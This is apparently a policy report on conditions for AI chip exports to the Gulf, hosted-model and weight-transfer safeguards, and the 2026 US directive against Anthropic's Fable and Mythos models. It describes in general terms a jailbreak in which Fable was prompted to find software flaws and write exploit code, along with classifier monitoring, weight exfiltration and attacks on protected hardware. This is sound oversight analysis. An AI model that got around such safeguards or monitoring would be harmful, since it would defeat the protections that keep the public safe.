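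According to the firm, KAUST extended an existing committee's duties instead of building a new compliance system. The committee had reviewed computing proposals since 2009, and its duties now include controls on AI models, checks on end use and rules for handling data. The firm describes the consultant's role in general terms, saying that it begins at the design stage and continues for as long as the machine runs. The consultant monitors compliance continuously instead of auditing once a year, passes problems on, and reports in a form that the government can validate. The white paper does not give the licence conditions or say how often the consultant reports.

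The firm concludes that this approach "is already working" on the evidence that KAUST met its deadlines, the machine is fast and researchers have used it for climate models, genomics and Arabic-language AI. This is good evidence that strict conditions need not ruin a research program. However, the white paper does not show whether the conditions stop misuse, because it has no data on matters such as how many applicants KAUST turned away, what violations the consultant found and what happened afterward.

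### G42's regulated environment

G42 is a state-backed Abu Dhabi company that develops AI and sells computing power through its division Core42. A committee can review a university's few hundred projects but not every job on a commercial cloud, so G42 relies more on automation. It runs its chips inside what Alvarez & Marsal call a Regulated Technology Environment, which G42 developed with the American and Emirati governments. Members of the Alvarez & Marsal team helped design it while they worked for another employer.

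The white paper describes the kind of controls such an environment needs. The operator verifies a customer's identity and affiliations before granting access, and approves a particular project rather than general use of the machine. It screens its own staff, tracks each chip by serial number and controls the export of trained model weights. The firm says that BIS has cited G42's framework as a model for future licences. But less is public about G42's controls than about KAUST's, because outsiders cannot read the rules that G42's customers and staff must follow.

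The firm again offers performance as proof, citing two AI models that G42 released and a Core42 cluster that ranked 20th in the world in November 2025. That cluster is in Buffalo, New York, where it needs no export licence, so its speed is not evidence about conditions in Abu Dhabi.

Microsoft placed an earlier condition on G42 in their April 2024 deal, which required G42 to end its relations with Huawei, according to Silicon UK's *US Revokes Biden-Era AI Export Rule*. The White House called this a positive development. Unlike KAUST's rules, which cover users and projects, this condition covered the recipient's other business partners. It makes sense as a first step, since a Chinese supplier that installs and maintains equipment in a data center may learn a lot about what happens there.

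The condition is fairly easy to check for equipment, which an inspector can see, but much harder for informal ties. It also did not end concerns about G42 in Washington. In May 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said the committee had raised concerns about G42 a year earlier and still wanted safeguards before further agreements. Just Security suggests that G42's reported ties to Huawei may have contributed to the State Department's later doubts about sending it chips.

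### The approvals of November 2025

American officials announced large AI partnerships with the Gulf states in May 2025, but BIS did not license the chip exports until November. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. That is enough to fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country, but Humain had spoken of 600,000 chips over three years and G42 had sought 100,000 a year.

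If each chip counts as one B300, the total for each company is:

35,000 × 54,000 = 1.89 billion TPP

Each company's chips amount to about 157 times the level at which the later remote-access rule begins to apply. Either company could cross that level by renting 223 of its chips, or 0.6%, to Chinese developers, so conditions on such a data center's customers have to work almost perfectly.

The department said that the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS would monitor compliance, but it did not say what the requirements were. According to Just Security, licences for the UAE limited remote access from China. The public does not know what the two companies have to report or how often, whether an outside assessor visits them, whether BIS may inspect without notice or what the penalty is for a breach. The department also said that BIS was still "engaging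 with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that the parties had not settled everything. If so, BIS gave up some of its bargaining power by announcing the approvals first.

It makes sense to keep part of a security plan secret, because a description of the locks and network defenses would help a thief. But this does not explain why the public cannot know how often Humain reports or who checks the reports. KAUST published its rules on applicants, screening and forbidden research without any obvious harm. Keeping such basic terms secret mainly stops outside experts from pointing out gaps and other buyers from learning what BIS will expect of them.

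### The UAE's new status in July 2026

G42's licence conditions mattered for less than a year. On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE out of two groups of countries that raise concerns about missiles and chemical and biological weapons, and into the group that includes America's closest allies. The text, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the licence requirement for advanced AI chips but makes an exception if the final recipient and all end users are on an approved list. The list has three parts:

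- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
- G42 and Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries.

Under the first entry, the Emirati armed forces can now import the most advanced AI chips without a licence, whereas KAUST's terms require the Saudi university to keep military work off its CPUs.

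Commentators' accounts of the rule seem to conflict. Just Security wrote that Washington had lifted restrictions on AI chips for the UAE, and that companies such as G42 could now buy them without the security conditions on earlier shipments. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that the rule does not generally ease exports of advanced chips. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, also say that the benefit is limited to the three approved groups.

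The two accounts describe different buyers. An Emirati start-up that was not on the list still needed a licence for advanced chips, and BIS could attach conditions to it. G42 needed no licence, so BIS could not use one to impose conditions on G42's new purchases. Just Security's account is therefore too broad for the country as a whole but correct for G42, which matters more than most other buyers combined. The exception also covers the eight American companies on the list, so it probably applies to most of the UAE's demand for advanced chips.

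All end users must be on the list, so G42 cannot pass chips to an unapproved company. This requirement probably did not stop G42 from renting them out, because BIS had long treated rented computing power as a service, not an export. That would explain why Just Security concluded that the limits on Chinese remote access no longer applied.

G42 may have kept its regulated environment running anyway. Morgan Lewis expects the compliance systems that Emirati companies built for earlier licences to shape what American officials want from others in the region. G42 also has a strong incentive to keep it running, because its approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and BIS considers an applicant's compliance record when it reviews a request. But if G42 stopped screening its staff, it would not be breaking a licence condition on the chips it has bought since July. BIS could only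 threaten to withdraw the approval or not renew it, and that threat is not very credible for a small lapse because the penalty is so heavy.

BIS estimated that the rule, which also covers many goods other than chips, would reduce licence applications by about 50 a year and save applicants 25 hours of paperwork, worth $950. Each application for AI chips had also given BIS a chance to question the buyer.

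### Becoming an American company

Under the July rule, G42 and Core42 must apply for renewed approval to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by the April deadline. BIS did not define the phrase. Export control specialists said they had never seen such a condition, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Becoming a U.S. company might mean registering in an American state, selling a majority of the shares to Americans or putting the sensitive parts of the business under a separate American board. G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to a US company.

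These options differ greatly in their value for oversight. Registration in Delaware would be quick but would change little in Abu Dhabi. American courts and regulators could easily enforce orders against an American majority owner, which could order G42's managers to hand over records. A separate board might achieve nearly as much if it controlled who could enter the data center and who could rent the chips. None of these options would identify the customers by itself, so BIS would still need the information that the licences once required.

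The Emirati government may not want to give up control of a national champion. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM in *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) that Abu Dhabi was more likely to keep G42's status than to restructure the company. A vague condition suits both sides as long as relations are good. It gives BIS a reason to reopen the terms in April but does not specify what G42 would have to do to satisfy them.

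### What changed in November 2026

Holland & Knight describe the November 2026 remote-access rule as imposing a new licence requirement on the UAE, with an exception for approved companies. In practice, BIS had been enforcing the same requirement since July by selectively applying a worldwide one. In November it removed the worldwide requirement, along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. If BIS had not named the UAE separately then, the country's new status would have left it with no licence requirement for these chips.

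The more important change is a new limit on remote access, which affects G42's customers. BIS had warned in July that being on the approved list does not override its controls on particular uses and users. The new limit is one of those controls, so it applies to chips for G42 even though G42 is on the list. In the four months between the warning and the new limit, the only comparable restriction was BIS's disputed reading of its 2023 rule.

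| Recipient | Before July 10, 2026 | From July 10 | From November 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 and Core42 | Licence with security and reporting conditions | No licence for AI chips until April 6, 2027 | The same, but with the limit on remote access |
| The eight US companies in the UAE | Licence | No licence, and no expiry date | The same, but with the limit on remote access |
| UAE government agencies | Licence | No licence | The same, but with the limit on remote access |
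| Other companies in the UAE | Licence | Licence | Licence, and the limit on remote access |
| Humain in Saudi Arabia | Licence with security and reporting conditions | No change | Licence, and the limit on remote access |

The November rule did not restore the rest of the old package, so G42 has no new duty to vet its staff, protect model weights or report to BIS on its security. In one respect, reporting even seems looser in the UAE than in Malaysia. BIS requires a monthly report on chips for American-owned data centers in Malaysia, but law firms' summaries mention no such report for American companies in the UAE. BIS could close this gap, without slowing any shipment, by making the same report a condition of staying on the approved list.

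Other governments will probably ask for the UAE's terms. Morgan Lewis expects the July rule to become a template for other Gulf or strategic partners, and Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to seek similar treatment. Before granting any such request, BIS would be wise to move the main conditions from the licences into the approved list.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, strikes hit two of Amazon's facilities in the UAE. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country, but officials cannot easily inspect a site that may come under attack. A dishonest operator could also claim that missing chips were destroyed in a strike, since serial numbers on burned processors are unreadable. An agreement for such a region should require the operator to keep its chip inventory records off-site, report losses within days and preserve the debris until an inspector has seen it.

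### Assessors and their clients

BIS does not have the staff to watch every large data center, so outside consultants like the one at KAUST may become common. Alvarez & Marsal estimates that an operator starting with no compliance staff will need 12 to 36 months to get a fully verified system running, at a single-digit percentage of the program's lifetime cost ($10 million to $90 million for a $1 billion program). The firm considers talent the tightest constraint because few people understand all three of the fields involved, which are export law, AI security and cloud engineering.

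These figures come from a seller, but they don't look implausible. The delay may also be shorter than the figures, because much of the compliance work could be done during construction. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data center in the UAE took about 22 months, according to Just Security. If compliance took 36 months, verified operation would begin more than a year after the building was ready. The burden would be heaviest for a small operator with a few hundred chips, for which Alvarez & Marsal itself recommends much lighter checks.

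The consultant's independence is a bigger worry than its cost. The white paper lists the consultant among the operator's expenses, and an assessor that depends on an operator for its fees has a reason not to annoy it. Microsoft's first review of its Israeli contract, in which an outside firm took part, found nothing wrong. If the same consultant advises on the design and then monitors the result, it is also reviewing its own work, and any flaw it reports may be its own mistake. The firm compares the role to independent assessment in finance, where such assessment has sometimes failed. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting services, and failed to stop one of the largest accounting frauds in American history.

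Approval by the Commerce Department is some protection, because a consultant that hid violations could lose the right to do this work. Alvarez & Marsal acknowledge that rules on accreditation, conflicts of interest and liability still have to be written, and say that the firm should not have a privileged voice in writing them. It would be sensible for the operator to pay a fee to BIS and for BIS to choose the assessor. The assessor would send its findings to BIS and the operator at the same time, serve for a fixed term and never assess a system it had helped to design. This might be hard while so few firms are qualified, but even with two or three, one firm could design a system and another could assess it.

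### Whether strict terms drive buyers to Huawei

The main argument against strict conditions is that buyers will go to China instead. Nvidia and AMD made this argument against the AI Diffusion Rule, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent 120 countries the message that they could not count on the United States for AI. If the companies are right, strict terms could leave regulators with less oversight than loose ones.

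Alvarez & Marsal give the best recent evidence for this view. Huawei had revenue of more than $127 billion in 2025 and spent $27.5 billion on research. In April 2026 it extended its hosted AI models to nine more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and it has announced a cluster of 500,000 AI processors for late 2026. But the revenue includes sales of phones and telephone networks, and Gulf customers cannot order a cluster that has only been announced.

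The alternatives to Nvidia's chips for training large models are still poor. EnterpriseAM reported in October 2026 that no rival matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for this work. Chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals. In May 2025 Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* described complaints that Huawei's Ascend chips communicated poorly with one another and that their software had performance problems. Huawei may have fixed some of this since, but it still produces far less computing power than Nvidia. BIS has also warned that using Ascend chips anywhere may violate American export rules, which matters to any company that hopes to buy from Nvidia later.

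Gulf buyers have accepted conditions and delays. G42 gave up its business with Huawei to get a deal with Microsoft, and KAUST accepted outside monitoring. After the announcements of May 2025, G42 and Humain waited half a year for licences to buy fewer chips than they wanted. There is no sign that either bought Chinese hardware to make up the difference, perhaps because so little was available.

The objection also conflates limits on quantity with security and reporting conditions. Nvidia and the governments that complained about the AI Diffusion Rule mainly objected to quantity limits and to the placement of those governments' countries in a lower tier. A buyer that can get only a third of the chips it needs has to find the rest elsewhere, but one that can get all of them by screening customers and filing monthly reports has much less reason to leave, particularly if the terms are predictable.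 Long delays and unexplained refusals are probably more likely to drive customers away than a demanding but published list of conditions.

The argument is stronger for customers that only want to run existing models. They need fewer chips and less communication between them, and they can use Huawei's hosted service without buying any hardware. A Saudi ministry that wants a chatbot may well choose Huawei's service over an American one with long forms. Light conditions are reasonable for these customers because the risk is also lower, while a 100-megawatt training center can bear the full set.

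## Conditions on hosted models and transferred weights

A ministry that only wants a chatbot can use a hosted model instead of buying chips. The supplier can see much more of that use than a chip seller can, but the contract determines whether it may monitor the use, how long it may keep the records and what action it may take. If the ministry receives the weights instead, it runs the model on its own machines, and the supplier sees nothing unless the contract provides for it.

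### Six conditions for hosted models

Identity checks let a supplier match access to the customer. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, are the same underlying model, and it is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company offered Fable to the public with strong protections, but gave Mythos, which has fewer, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable relies mainly on its protections to prevent misuse, so the identity check on its users can be fairly light, but Mythos users need a strict one.

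Misuse monitoring on Fable relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for harmful hacking. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model answers it instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who gets around them will often reach only something harmless. But some misuse, such as distillation, is visible only across thousands of conversations, so the supplier has to keep records to detect it. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

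Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this policy has real downsides with customers but lets the company study and counter jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's protections. Thirty days is enough to investigate a recent attack but would be too short for a case like Microsoft's, where the Israeli military had been storing phone calls for years before reporters found out. A contract can keep the short period and add a duty to preserve the logs when a credible allegation appears.

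A duty to report incidents needs a threshold because a popular model attracts some malicious requests every day. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. An agreement could require a report within a day for each high-scoring jailbreak and a monthly summary of the rest.

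The supplier also needs the right to update protections without the customer's consent. Anthropic used this right in June 2026, when it trained a new classifier in about two weeks to block a reported jailbreak. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, a change that a customer might try to prevent by contract. A guarantee that a model will stay exactly the same for five years would leave known flaws in place that long. A better clause would let the supplier tighten protections at any time, but require it to notify customers and review requests it wrongly blocked.

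Finally, the contract should not waive access for regulators or independent evaluators. A promise to resist a regulator's requests, like the one Google made in Project Nimbus, can make all the other records useless to anyone but the signatories.

### Zero retention and isolated deployments

Some customers want zero retention, where the supplier deletes each request and answer as soon as the model has replied. Governments often want an isolated deployment for secret work, with a copy of the model on a network the supplier's staff cannot reach. Both have legitimate uses, but they weaken the six conditions in different ways.

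| Condition | Under zero retention | In an isolated deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Little change | The supplier knows the agency but not the individual users |
| Misuse monitoring | Live blocking works, but the supplier cannot look back for patterns | Only the customer sees the alerts |
| Log retention | No record of what users asked | The customer holds the logs, if anyone does |
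| Incident reports | The supplier can report a blocked request but not what led up to it | The customer decides what to report |
| Updates to protections | The supplier can install them but has less evidence of what needs fixing | The customer decides when to install them |
| Access for regulators and evaluators | They can test the model but cannot study its past use | They need security clearance and the customer's cooperation |

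Zero retention mainly harms investigations. If a supplier learns on Friday that a jailbreak worked on Monday, it can block the technique from then on, but it cannot find out who used it or what they got. One compromise is to keep only the conversations that a classifier flags and delete the rest at once. This protects most of the customer's privacy, but the supplier loses the record of any attack the classifier misses.

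In an isolated deployment, the supplier cannot see or stop misuse. A contract can restore some oversight by assigning it to someone inside the customer's government. The customer would run the supplier's classifiers on its own network, install updates within a fixed number of days and keep logs for an inspector who has the necessary clearance and does not report to the unit using the model. The supplier would learn only whether the inspector had found a breach. That is much less than it would know about an ordinary customer, but better than relying on the unit to report itself.

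### Conditions for transferred weights

The holder of a model's weights has a file that it can copy, so storage security matters more than any other condition. The usual measures are encryption, a short list of people with access and a limit on how fast data can leave the building. The last of these works because weights are large and answers are small. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 × 10^12 bytes. If the network lets out only 100,000 bytes per second, a thief needs this long to send the file:

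2 × 10^12 ÷ 100,000 = 2 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 231 days

The same connection can carry text to about 500 users at once, if each receives 50 words or word fragments a second at four bytes each. A thief who compressed the weights to half a byte per parameter would still need 58 days to send them out over this connection, and would have to block legitimate answers during that time. The bandwidth limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, so the recipient also has to control physical access.

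A ban on copying and onward transfer is hard to enforce because copying leaves the original unchanged. The supplier can give each recipient a slightly different version of the weights so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. This helps to assign blame but does not recover the leaked copy, and a recipient may erase the difference by training the model further.

Limits on altering a model's protections are also hard to verify. A recipient often has good reason to train a model further, for example on its own language or laws, and this can damage the protections by accident as well as on purpose. The agreement can require the recipient to repeat a set of safety tests after each change and to keep running the supplier's classifiers alongside the model. An inspector can compare hashes to check that the weights in use match an approved version, but only on the machines that the recipient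 discloses.

Deletion duties are the weakest of these conditions. When the agreement ends, the recipient must destroy its copies and an officer must sign a statement confirming it. The statement mostly gives the supplier a party to sue if it is false, because nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

Protected hardware can turn a deletion duty into something the supplier controls. It applies confidential computing in four steps:

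1. The supplier sends the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key.
2. The recipient's chip sends signed evidence that it is genuine and is running approved software.
3. The supplier checks the evidence and releases a key that works only inside that chip and expires after, say, 30 days.
4. At the end of the agreement the supplier stops renewing the key, and the encrypted file becomes useless.

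Under this arrangement the supplier can again end access, and the recipient can still keep its questions private. But the recipient has the chips in its own building and can attack them for as long as it likes. Baker and colleagues think skilled attackers can probably defeat security features of this kind today, and someone who extracts the weights once has them permanently. The method therefore suits a company or a friendly ministry better than a rival state's intelligence agency.

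None of this is possible when a developer publishes the weights, because there is no list of recipients to inspect, no key to withhold and no agreed storage to secure. The developer can only set licence terms and sue any violators it manages to find.

### The export control on weights

The United States briefly had a rule for transfers abroad, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which created a new export classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that a company would have needed a licence to send weights anywhere in the world if training the model had taken more than 10^26 operations, and that BIS would have refused applications by default. A cluster of 10,000 chips like the one in the compute accounting example would take about 290 days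 to do that many operations.

According to the law firm King & Spalding, the control also covered weights produced abroad with chips based on American technology, but it excluded models with published weights. This exclusion was practical, since an export licence cannot keep a file in the country once anyone can download it. It also let developers avoid the control by publishing their models' weights.

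To stop foreign developers from training such models on rented American computers, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* told cloud providers to treat it as a warning sign if they were helping certain foreign-owned customers train them. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS never enforced the control on weights and removed the classification on November 19, 2026. Nobody knows, therefore, how BIS would have detected a transfer over the internet.

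Meanwhile, the Commerce Department had used its export powers on two hosted models. They were a strange priority for oversight because Anthropic could already monitor them and switch them off.

### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable and Mythos. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic, which had made Fable available to hundreds of millions of people, switched off both models for every customer that day.

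The letter came after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's protections. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government was concerned the method gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic disagreed. It tested older models on the same tasks, and several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All the models it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

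If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. The government never published its own evidence. It did have reason to move fast. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds a factual basis in the public record for concern about what foreign military intelligence services could do with such models. Amazon's report had also come from a large and technically competent company.

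The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence. Officials have sent such letters fairly often to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was new. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and were not legally required to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

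### Why a nationality condition shut out everyone

Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A supplier of a hosted model usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and apparent connection location, none of which establishes nationality. A location filter would misclassify both a Canadian student in Ohio and an American in Toronto, and a business account may have thousands of users whom the supplier has never identified.

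Checking passports would not always have been enough to identify foreign persons. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the definition of a foreign person excludes lawful residents of the United States, so a German citizen with the right immigration papers could have kept access. Anthropic would have needed to collect and check those papers for every user on a Friday evening, which left it to either violate the order or cut off everyone.

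The department's second letter, on June 26, used a condition that Anthropic could check. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Anthropic knew which organizations had accounts, so it could compare them with a list without checking where each employee was born. The condition also suited the risk better, since employing foreign nationals doesn't make a hospital or power company that defends its network dangerous.

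A condition on access therefore has to be checkable with data that the supplier already holds or can collect before the duty begins. If the department had asked Anthropic what it knew about its users, the department could have limited access to approved organizations, blocked the reported technique or required identity documents after a month's notice. Each of these measures would have left most customers with a working model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Such controls are reasonable for a model with few users and dangerous abilities, but the supplier of a public chatbot would have to collect identity documents from millions of people to stop a few, who could borrow someone else's account.

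### The terms of restoration

On June 30 the department dropped the licence requirement for both models, and on July 1 Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide. At first, only the approved American organizations regained access to Mythos. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to inform it "of any malicious activity".

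Anthropic also installed its new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Others could check this repair, and government researchers tested both the old and new protections. The terms in Lutnick's letter, at least as quoted, are less specific. They set no deadline for reports and don't define malicious activity, which could mean anything from a single request for a virus to a campaign against a power grid. The promise to work together on future releases could range from a phone call to a veto. Anthropic's proposed severity scale would make the reporting duty much clearer.

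The episode may also make companies hesitate to report flaws they find in a partner's model, and these conditions depend on such reports. Amazon's researchers found a flaw, the government heard of it, and within days Anthropic's customers lost the product. Agreements could reduce the fear of reporting by giving the supplier a short, fixed period to repair a flaw before the government restricts access, unless the flaw scores high enough to be an emergency.

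### The legal challenge

Anthropic complied with the directive and did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion is an American company that builds software for litigators and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that on June 23 Legion asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside, claiming that losing Fable caused it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm. Legion also planned to seek a preliminary order against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). The government lifted the controls a week after the filing, which removed most of the practical reason for such an order.

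Legion's case raised the question of whether a company exports a model when a foreigner sends it a prompt. The argument against the department is strong. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company releases the technology itself. Fable users receive only answers, not the weights or code. BIS had also told companies since 2009 that remote use of software was not an export. The letter applied to every country, although the military intelligence provision it cited covers only a limited group.

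The department's best reply is that if a Chinese developer can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers, a technique called distillation, then access may amount to a slow transfer of the technology. *Harvard Law Review* argues that this would probably fail because of how the export rules treat finished software. Showing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as exporting its source code, even though someone can laboriously work out the source code from the program. The comparison seems right, though distillation is probably easier and more valuable than most work of that kind. Congress could settle the matter with the Remote Access Security Act.

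### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon has objected to Anthropic's conditions for the opposite reason, that they restrict the government too much. After the company refused to drop its exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the department labelled it a supply chain risk in early March 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the President and the defense secretary also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even if unrelated to the military.

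The department had used two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The cases rested on the same facts but ended differently.

| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does it require bad intent? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
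| Free speech | The label was retaliation for public criticism | The label followed from a refused contract term |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

In California, Judge Rita Lin called the government's record "slim". According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after applying the label, which seems inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Her reasoning is persuasive on the wider ban, because a contractor's use of Claude to draft holiday schedules for civilian staff does not endanger a military operation.

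The appeals court in Washington considered a narrower measure, the removal of Anthropic's products from the department's own contracts. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence the majority relied on. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable for the department to fear that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law required malice, which nobody had shown.

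The ruling creates a problem for conditions that preserve oversight, because a supplier's right to improve a model's protections is also a reason to exclude the supplier. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, its model for government customers, after deployment. The majority still found a risk because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Isolating a deployed model does not remove this risk, because the supplier trained it before deployment. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the majority excused the department's failure to follow the required procedure before acting.

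On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts, but the California court's order still blocks the wider ban.

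### Who should limit a government customer

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic control. Voters elect the people who command the military, Congress decides what the military may do, and courts can hear complaints, but nobody elected Anthropic. If a company can decide that a planned operation breaks its terms, it has a veto over national defense and may use it at the worst possible time. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, made this point on CNBC in November 2026. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his remarks, in which he said that Anthropic's terms excluded battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who supplies the department if not weapons developers.

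His description is much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic has publicly defended. The full contract terms are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether he exaggerated or the written terms went beyond those exceptions.

Anthropic's side also has a good argument. "Lawful" covers everything Congress has not yet forbidden, and legislators wrote most surveillance law before machines could read every message a country sends. Government lawyers also decide in secret what the law allows on a classified network, and a citizen harmed by its use may never find out. The developer knows better than a general where its model makes mistakes. And a contractual limit isn't a veto if the customer reads it before signing and can buy from someone else, as the Pentagon did.

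The Pentagon is right that a supplier should not be able to reinterpret its terms in the middle of an operation. Anthropic is also right that, during negotiations, a supplier should be free to say what it will not sell, and the government should be free to go elsewhere without punishing the company's unrelated business. Ideally, Congress would set the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons for all suppliers. Otherwise, the Pentagon can keep asking suppliers until one agrees to fewer limits.

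Somebody has to check that limits are followed, whoever sets them. Anthropic could not have monitored an isolated deployment for mass surveillance, so its exceptions would have depended largely on the Pentagon's assurances. The department's inspector general, an internal watchdog who can see classified work, could sample the logs and report breaches to Congress. This would leave commanders in charge of operations and still give the limit some force. It would also have worked with the looser terms that Google accepted if those terms had made the forbidden uses a breach.

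### Access before release

Governments can also examine a model before anyone uses it. Mayer Brown explains that an executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary system for AI developers and the US government to cooperate on the release of advanced models. The order also set up an interagency clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

The system has not seemed entirely voluntary. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI agreed but said this should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". He was right to separate testing from choosing customers. An evaluator can find out what a model does without deciding who may buy it, and a developer will probably show an evaluator more if the results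 don't also determine its sales. The Commerce Department currently does both jobs, because it houses BIS and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models.

Evaluators need enough access to find what users will find later. Someone who tests only the public version can learn how well the protections work, but not what the model can do without them. A good agreement provides versions with and without the protections, along with the classifiers, so that the evaluator can measure the danger and the protections separately. Anthropic has promised the government early access to models and their protections, staff to help with the tests, and computing power. These promises cover designated government partners, so outside researchers would need their own agreements.

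Time matters because rare failures are hard to find. Suppose an evaluator makes *n* independent attempts to break a model's protections and all of them fail. The highest success rate *p* that still fits this result at 95% confidence comes from:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Even if 10,000 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be 3 in 10,000. A million similar attempts by the public would then succeed about 300 times. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their success rate could be higher. Before Fable's release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers worked on its protections for thousands of hours and found no method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Three days after the release, the government was acting on Amazon's narrow method. Access before release therefore helps evaluators find large dangers but cannot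 rule out small ones. Evaluators should keep their access after release and test again whenever the supplier changes the protections.

Suppliers have more reason to resist freedom to publish than any other term. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers agree its protections are "extraordinarily strong". This may well be true, but the public heard it from the company that CAISI had tested. An agreement should let the evaluator publish its own conclusions, including unfavorable ones, without the supplier's approval. The supplier could correct factual errors and ask for a delay of up to 90 days for details that would help an attacker, as is common for software flaws. It should not be able to end the evaluator's access because it dislikes the findings.

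## Rights to suspend or withdraw access

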